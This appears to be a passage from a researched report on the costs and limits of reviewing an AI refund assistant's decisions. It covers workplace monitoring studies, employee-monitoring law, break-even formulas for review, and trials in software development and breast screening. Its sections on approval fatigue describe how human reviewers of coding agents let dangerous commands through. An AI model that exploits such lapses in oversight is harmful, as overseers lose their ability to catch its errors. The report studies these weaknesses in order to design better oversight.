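The refund record also shows how quickly staff respond. The assistant asked for approval of the boots refund at 10:02:20 and employee 117 gave it at 10:41:07, so anyone with access can see that the approval took almost 39 minutes. A month of these timestamps would be enough to rank supervisors by speed. Bernstein's review *Making Transparency Transparent* describes a broader shift from people observing technology to technology observing people.

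An earlier field experiment suggests that watching people closely can make them work less well. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a factory in southern China that made mobile phones and similar devices, where managers could see across the whole floor. Three Chinese-born students worked on the production lines without revealing that they were researchers. They found that workers knew faster ways to do their tasks but hid them, and went back to the official method when a manager approached. Explaining an improvement took time, and being caught using one could get a worker in trouble.

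Bernstein returned intending to test more transparency, but changed his plan after a worker said the workers would be more productive with curtains around the line. He put curtains around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared these four groups with 28 others for five months.

| Units without defects per hour | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
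| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Lines without curtains | 219.1 | 218.2 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour, or 11.5%, relative to the others. Bernstein reports an improvement of as much as 10% to 15%. When he allows for fixed differences between lines, his estimates are lower, at 14.5 to 16.7 units, or about 7% to 8%, but still statistically significant.

The night shift's results are evidence against the possibility that the workers tried harder because they knew someone was studying them. That shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift, yet its output rose by 35 units, compared with 13 for the day shift. According to the workers, about a third of the gain came from solving small problems on the spot, a third from trying out new ideas, and a third from fewer interruptions and less need to hide. On one line, for example, they copied down the English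 error messages they couldn't read, had them translated and posted the translations beside the computers. They could then fix simple faults without waiting for an engineer.

### How far does the factory result carry over?

The curtains hid how people worked, but managers could still see each line's output and defects through the computer system. A harmful shortcut would have shown up as fewer good devices. With refunds, however, an employee who pays a claim without looking at the photographs appears faster, and nobody sees the mistake unless they check the case. The experiment therefore doesn't support hiding payments, approvals or decisions from an auditor.

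There is a case for leaving some of the work unrecorded. The retailer doesn't need to store how long an employee looked at each screen, the sentences he deleted from a draft, or the questions he asked a colleague. If he finds a quicker way to compare photographs, he should be able to try it on a few cases before he has to justify it.

The workers also kept adjusting the figures they wrote on a whiteboard, so that hourly output looked steady to anyone outside the curtain. Screens inside showed the true figures. The handwritten reports remained inaccurate despite the privacy, which is a good reason to have software record payments and approvals automatically.

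Bernstein studied groups of workers in one factory, and warns that privacy for individuals may have different effects. He cites research by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive colleagues could see them. He also had no chance to remove the curtains and see whether output fell again.

*The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) examines a setting closer to office work. Sensors in trucks, computers and handheld devices already tracked how mechanics at an American gas company spent their time, but only supervisors saw the results. The company let mechanics in four work centres see their own and their teammates' figures, and seven other centres served as a control group. Time labelled "nonproductive" fell by 11% relative to the control group, but productive time did not clearly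 rise. The mechanics mostly wanted to avoid standing out, and one said the data led people to "conform, not excel".

Since supervisors tracked both groups, this experiment can't show whether tracking itself helps or harms. It does suggest that if the retailer showed its refund staff a chart of minutes per case, they would probably avoid the longest times, perhaps by passing on difficult customers, without making better decisions.

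### How record-keeping changes the work

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for an organisation reorganising its work so that it can produce records. They build on Philip Agre's account of how computers came to track work. Somebody divides an activity into units that a computer can record, and people then have to work in those units and begin to adapt to the recording. The retailer's reason codes for reversals are such units. An employee who reverses a refusal because three small doubts added up still has to choose one code.

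The researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about the system automatically | 87% |
| Record-keeping changed their organisation | 58% |
| Their organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
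| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| They see reuse of the data as a concern | 18% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, and some said employees had become more careful. Others described staff who were "less active with their work" or had an "Orwellian feeling". One reported that people had made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets and then reversed them after the audit. An append-only log would preserve both the changes and their reversal, but it can't stop employees from entering a convenient reason for them.

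The survey can't show how common resistance is, because its respondents came from an online recruitment platform, mostly had five years' experience or less, and were reporting on their colleagues. The questions also covered all kinds of algorithmic systems, not only AI agents. The gap between the 47% and the 18% is still worrying, because it suggests that many organisations use these records to judge staff without thinking of that as a second purpose.

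### Rules on monitoring staff

The GDPR's three principles protect employees as well as customers. An employer can seldom rely on employees' consent, because they may not feel free to refuse. The employer must assess the risks before monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and regulators generally regard systematic monitoring of staff as a warning sign of such risk. Article 88 also lets member states add their own employment rules.

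Germany has some of the strictest rules on monitoring staff. Under section 87 of its Works Constitution Act, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in the introduction of technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A retailer with a works council would therefore need the council's agreement, or a conciliation board's decision, before recording approvals under employee numbers.

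The European Court of Human Rights has also stressed the importance of notifying employees about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages on a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect the employee's privacy, partly because its national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. New York State requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, but not to consult anyone. These rules can apply to the refund assistant's log even if the AI Act's requirement to notify workers does not.

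### Should audit logs count in performance ratings?

There is a good case for barring the use of these records in pay decisions, because people who know that a record will affect their pay have a reason to make it look better. A supervisor rated on approval times could approve every refund within seconds, and the log would show perfect compliance with the $200 rule even though nobody had looked at the boots.

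The figures for individuals are also unreliable. Suppose the manager checks 25 random cases a month for each employee. One employee is wrong in 3% of cases and a colleague in 1%. The first employee's sample will contain no errors in 47% of months, and the colleague's will contain at least one in 22%. A monthly ranking based on these samples would often reflect luck.

The strongest objection to a complete ban is that it would protect staff at the expense of customers, because some employees are careless or dishonest. If employee 117 approves refunds to her own card, the retailer must be able to use the log against her. It also has to know which reviewers miss most of the planted errors, so that it can train them or recheck their cases.

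A narrower rule would allow the retailer to use identified records to investigate a specific incident, correct cases and decide who needs training, but not to rank employees or set their pay. Managers would normally see team results. To learn who employee 117 is, a manager would have to give the log's custodian a reason. The employee would be told, and could see the same entries and reply to them. If the retailer wants to rate individual performance, it can agree on separate measures with staff and explain them openly.

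Neither Bernstein nor Chappidi and colleagues tested a rule like this, so its effect on the honesty of records is unknown. Staff are more likely to trust the rule if the software enforces it. If any manager can still sort the log by employee, staff have only the retailer's promise that nobody will.

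## How much time and money does visibility take?

Once an engineer has set up the log so that managers can't sort it by employee, keeping that restriction costs almost nothing. Case reviews and handoffs cost money every month because they take people's time. The table is based on three assumptions: staff cost the retailer $30 an hour, an engineer costs $100 an hour, and a review takes four minutes.

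| Cost | Assumption | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a random sample | 150 cases, 10 hours | $300 |
| Reviewing every decision | 9,000 cases, 600 hours | $18,000 |
| Staff for handoffs | 1,200 conversations of 12 minutes, 240 hours | $7,200 |
| Engineering | 160 hours to build the records and screens, spread over three years | about $440 |
| Storage | 650 gigabytes, mostly photographs, at 2 cents each | $13 |

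The 240 hours for handoffs are a minimum, because keeping queues short at busy times requires spare staff. Four minutes per review is plausible for a narrow check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check the income figures in a food assistance case, and about 7.5 minutes to check more of the case. At 7.5 minutes each, reviewing all 9,000 refund decisions would take 1,125 hours.

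The table leaves out delay and lost attention. Signing and storing a log entry delays a refund by a fraction of a second, but the boots customer waited almost 39 minutes for a supervisor. If she had written on a Friday evening and no supervisor worked weekends, she would have waited until Monday.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Suppose that a share *p* of decisions is wrong, reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, each error they catch saves an amount *L*, and each review costs *r*. Reviewing *N* cases costs *N* × *r* and saves *N* × *p* × *c* × *L* on average. *N* cancels out, so review pays when

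*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

With an error rate of 2%, a catch rate of 60% and a cost of $2 a review, *L* must exceed $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60), or about $167. This is the cost of the roughly 83 reviews needed, on average, to catch one error.

| Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Monthly cost | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 decisions | 2% | $18,000 | $167 |
| 300 refunds to unfamiliar accounts | 3% | $600 | $111 |
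| 900 flagged cases | 10% | $1,800 | $33 |

If the average error costs $100, reviewing everything costs $18,000 and prevents $10,800 in losses. But requiring approval for refunds over $200 saves more than it costs, as long as those refunds are wrong at least as often as the rest and the retailer can't recover money refunded by mistake.

*Counting the Bandages* gives a similar break-even point in minutes, which is useful when errors mainly take up staff time. Skipping review saves the retailer four minutes a case but lets through 1.2 more errors per hundred cases, so it is worthwhile only if fixing an error takes less than 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours.

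The formula depends on the true error rate, and a reviewer who underestimates it will check too little. The same paper reports a test of this in which an AI reviewer checked financial briefs that another AI system had drafted. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model and no people.

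### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. If reviewers reverse 1% of correct decisions, and each reversal costs as much as an uncaught error, the net benefit per review falls from 0.012 × *L* to 0.0022 × *L*. The break-even loss then rises from $167 to about $909.

The value of review also depends on whose losses the retailer counts. When the assistant wrongly refuses a $240 refund for a coat, the customer loses $240 and the retailer keeps it. Unless she complains or shops elsewhere, the error looks like a gain in the retailer's accounts, and no review to prevent it would seem worthwhile. A retailer that wants to treat customers fairly has to set *L* at the full refund, whichever side loses the money.

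The manager also learns about the system from reviews, so a review can be worth more than the errors it catches. Her random sample of 150 cases costs $300 and catches 1.8 errors on average. At $100 per error, that is worth $180, so by the rule she should stop. But with a 60% catch rate, the sample also has about a one-in-three chance of exposing at least one of the forty wrongly refused coats. From that one case she could find the rest, for which the retailer owes customers $9,600. The sample also provides the error rate that the rule depends on.

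### Approvals that nobody reads

People catch a smaller share of problems when they have too much to approve. Researchers call this approval fatigue, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes it as users no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask permission hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. In a better test, researchers replaced one prompt for each of 1,053 paid testers with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

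Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had little to lose. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. If refund reviewers' catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 18%, the break-even loss would rise from $167 to about $570.

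Fatigue is one of several reasons people approve without checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described skipping reviews under time pressure.

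Requiring more approvals could therefore make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When software sent the reviewer all 125 of a coding agent's proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet measured how many reviews it takes before adding more does harm with real reviewers.

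Asking fewer and better questions may help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is some reason to ask a supervisor once about a whole refund, with the amount, account, photographs and reason on one screen, instead of once for every tool call. However, the difference may be partly or wholly because plans give people more to disagree with.

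### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. Output meant the number of accepted pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

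| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. For every 100 changes before, there were now about 310. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39, but these were a smaller share of the total. About 99 changes had no human review, up from 11.

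Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company's target measured none of this, so the results would have looked just as good if nobody had reviewed anything.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But the researchers warn that such measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased each developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, less than the raw doubling. They consider this gain an upper bound for the industry because the company had generous AI budgets and many new projects. Counting changes also doesn't measure how useful they were.

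### Does oversight cancel the savings from AI?

Reviewing an AI assistant's work can use up all the time it saves if checking the work takes as long as doing it. Suppose a retailer's employee needs 12 minutes to decide a refund without the assistant, so 9,000 refunds take 1,800 hours. If reviewing all of the assistant's decisions takes 600 hours, a third of the saving is lost, and the retailer can't get the work done more than three times as fast, however quick the assistant is. *Counting the Bandages* calculates a similar ceiling of 3.6 times for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a set of professional tasks. OpenAI had advertised frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts on those tasks, without counting review time.

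How much a reviewer must check depends partly on what the system provides. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work. When the models stated no confidence, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of the output. When they cited sources and stated their confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a working office would probably have to check more.

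The Alibaba customer service experiment described earlier suggests a smaller saving than full automation would bring, since 65% of the chats that began with the AI agent passed to a person. Health care has stronger evidence that AI can save work while people still oversee it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, two radiologists read every breast scan under standard practice. With AI, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a 45% reduction.

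*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the actual workload fell by 44%, while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for AI screening being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

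A person still read every scan, so MASAI doesn't show that unreviewed AI decisions are safe. Not every clinic would save 44% either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving depends on the risk threshold the operator chooses.

Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of food assistance payments. From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of these benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In the simulation, getting a typical state below 6% cost about seven times as much when reviewers had only a statistical risk score as when they also had AI flags pointing to specific discrepancies. Either way, review generally cost much less than the penalty. But Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, compared with ten minutes and 50% for an ordinary check of one part of a case. Much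 of the flags' cost advantage comes from those assumptions, which no one has confirmed with a state's AI tool.

### Spending review time where errors cost most

The retailer can automatically record all 9,000 decisions, sample the routine ones, and have people approve those that are costly or hard to undo. It can also review the flagged cases, since errors there are the cheapest to find. The table's figures are based on a 60% catch rate, no overlap between the groups, and the usual 2% error rate for refunds over $200.

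| Cases | When a person looks | Number | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Afterwards | 150 | 10 | 2 |
| Flagged as doubtful | Before the outcome takes effect | 900 | 60 | 54 |
| Refunds over $200 | Before payment | 400 | 27 | 5 |
| Refunds to unfamiliar accounts | Before payment | 300 | 20 | 5 |
| **All four groups** | | 1,750 | 117 | 66 |
| **Uniform review** | Before the outcome takes effect | 9,000 | 600 | 108 |

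The tiered scheme costs $3,500 a month, compared with $18,000 for uniform review, and catches about 60% as many errors. Uniform review catches more only if reviewers stay alert. If reading 9,000 cases lowered their catch rate to 18%, they would find 32 errors, about half as many as under the tiered scheme.

### How a badly set tier shifts costs to customers

Suppose the retailer saves another $1,800 by no longer reviewing flagged cases. The two remaining approval rules apply only to payments, so a person now sees a refusal only if it is in the random sample. Reviewers would catch about one of the 90 wrong refusals each month. At $100 per refusal, the rest would cost customers about $8,900 a month, minus whatever they recovered by complaining, and the retailer's accounts would show only the $1,800 saving. The motor insurer described earlier has a similar imbalance, because only its denials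 skip human review.

The retailer could instead extend the approval requirement to refusals over $200. If there are 200 a month, reviewing them takes 13 hours and costs $400. A supervisor would then see the $240 coat case before the customer received a refusal.

A dollar threshold for reviewing errors can still exclude people for whom small sums matter. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, written for states that administer food assistance, recommends concentrating on the largest errors. Its example of a small error is a missed cost-of-living adjustment that changes a household's benefit by only $10 to $20, too little to count towards the state's error rate. This approach makes sense for a state trying to avoid a penalty, but a household underpaid by $15 a month loses $180 a year, and a reviewer may never look at its case.

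Too much review can also delay customers and create more work for them. With a $20 approval threshold, most people owed a refund would have to wait for a supervisor. Chohlas-Wood warns that incorrect AI flags could also lead agencies to ask applicants for more documents. An applicant might spend an evening looking for old payslips while the agency counts only the reviewer's five minutes. Chohlas-Wood recommends measuring processing times and the burden on applicants alongside error rates and review costs. The retailer could similarly record, for each tier, how long customers wait and how often staff ask them for something they have already sent.
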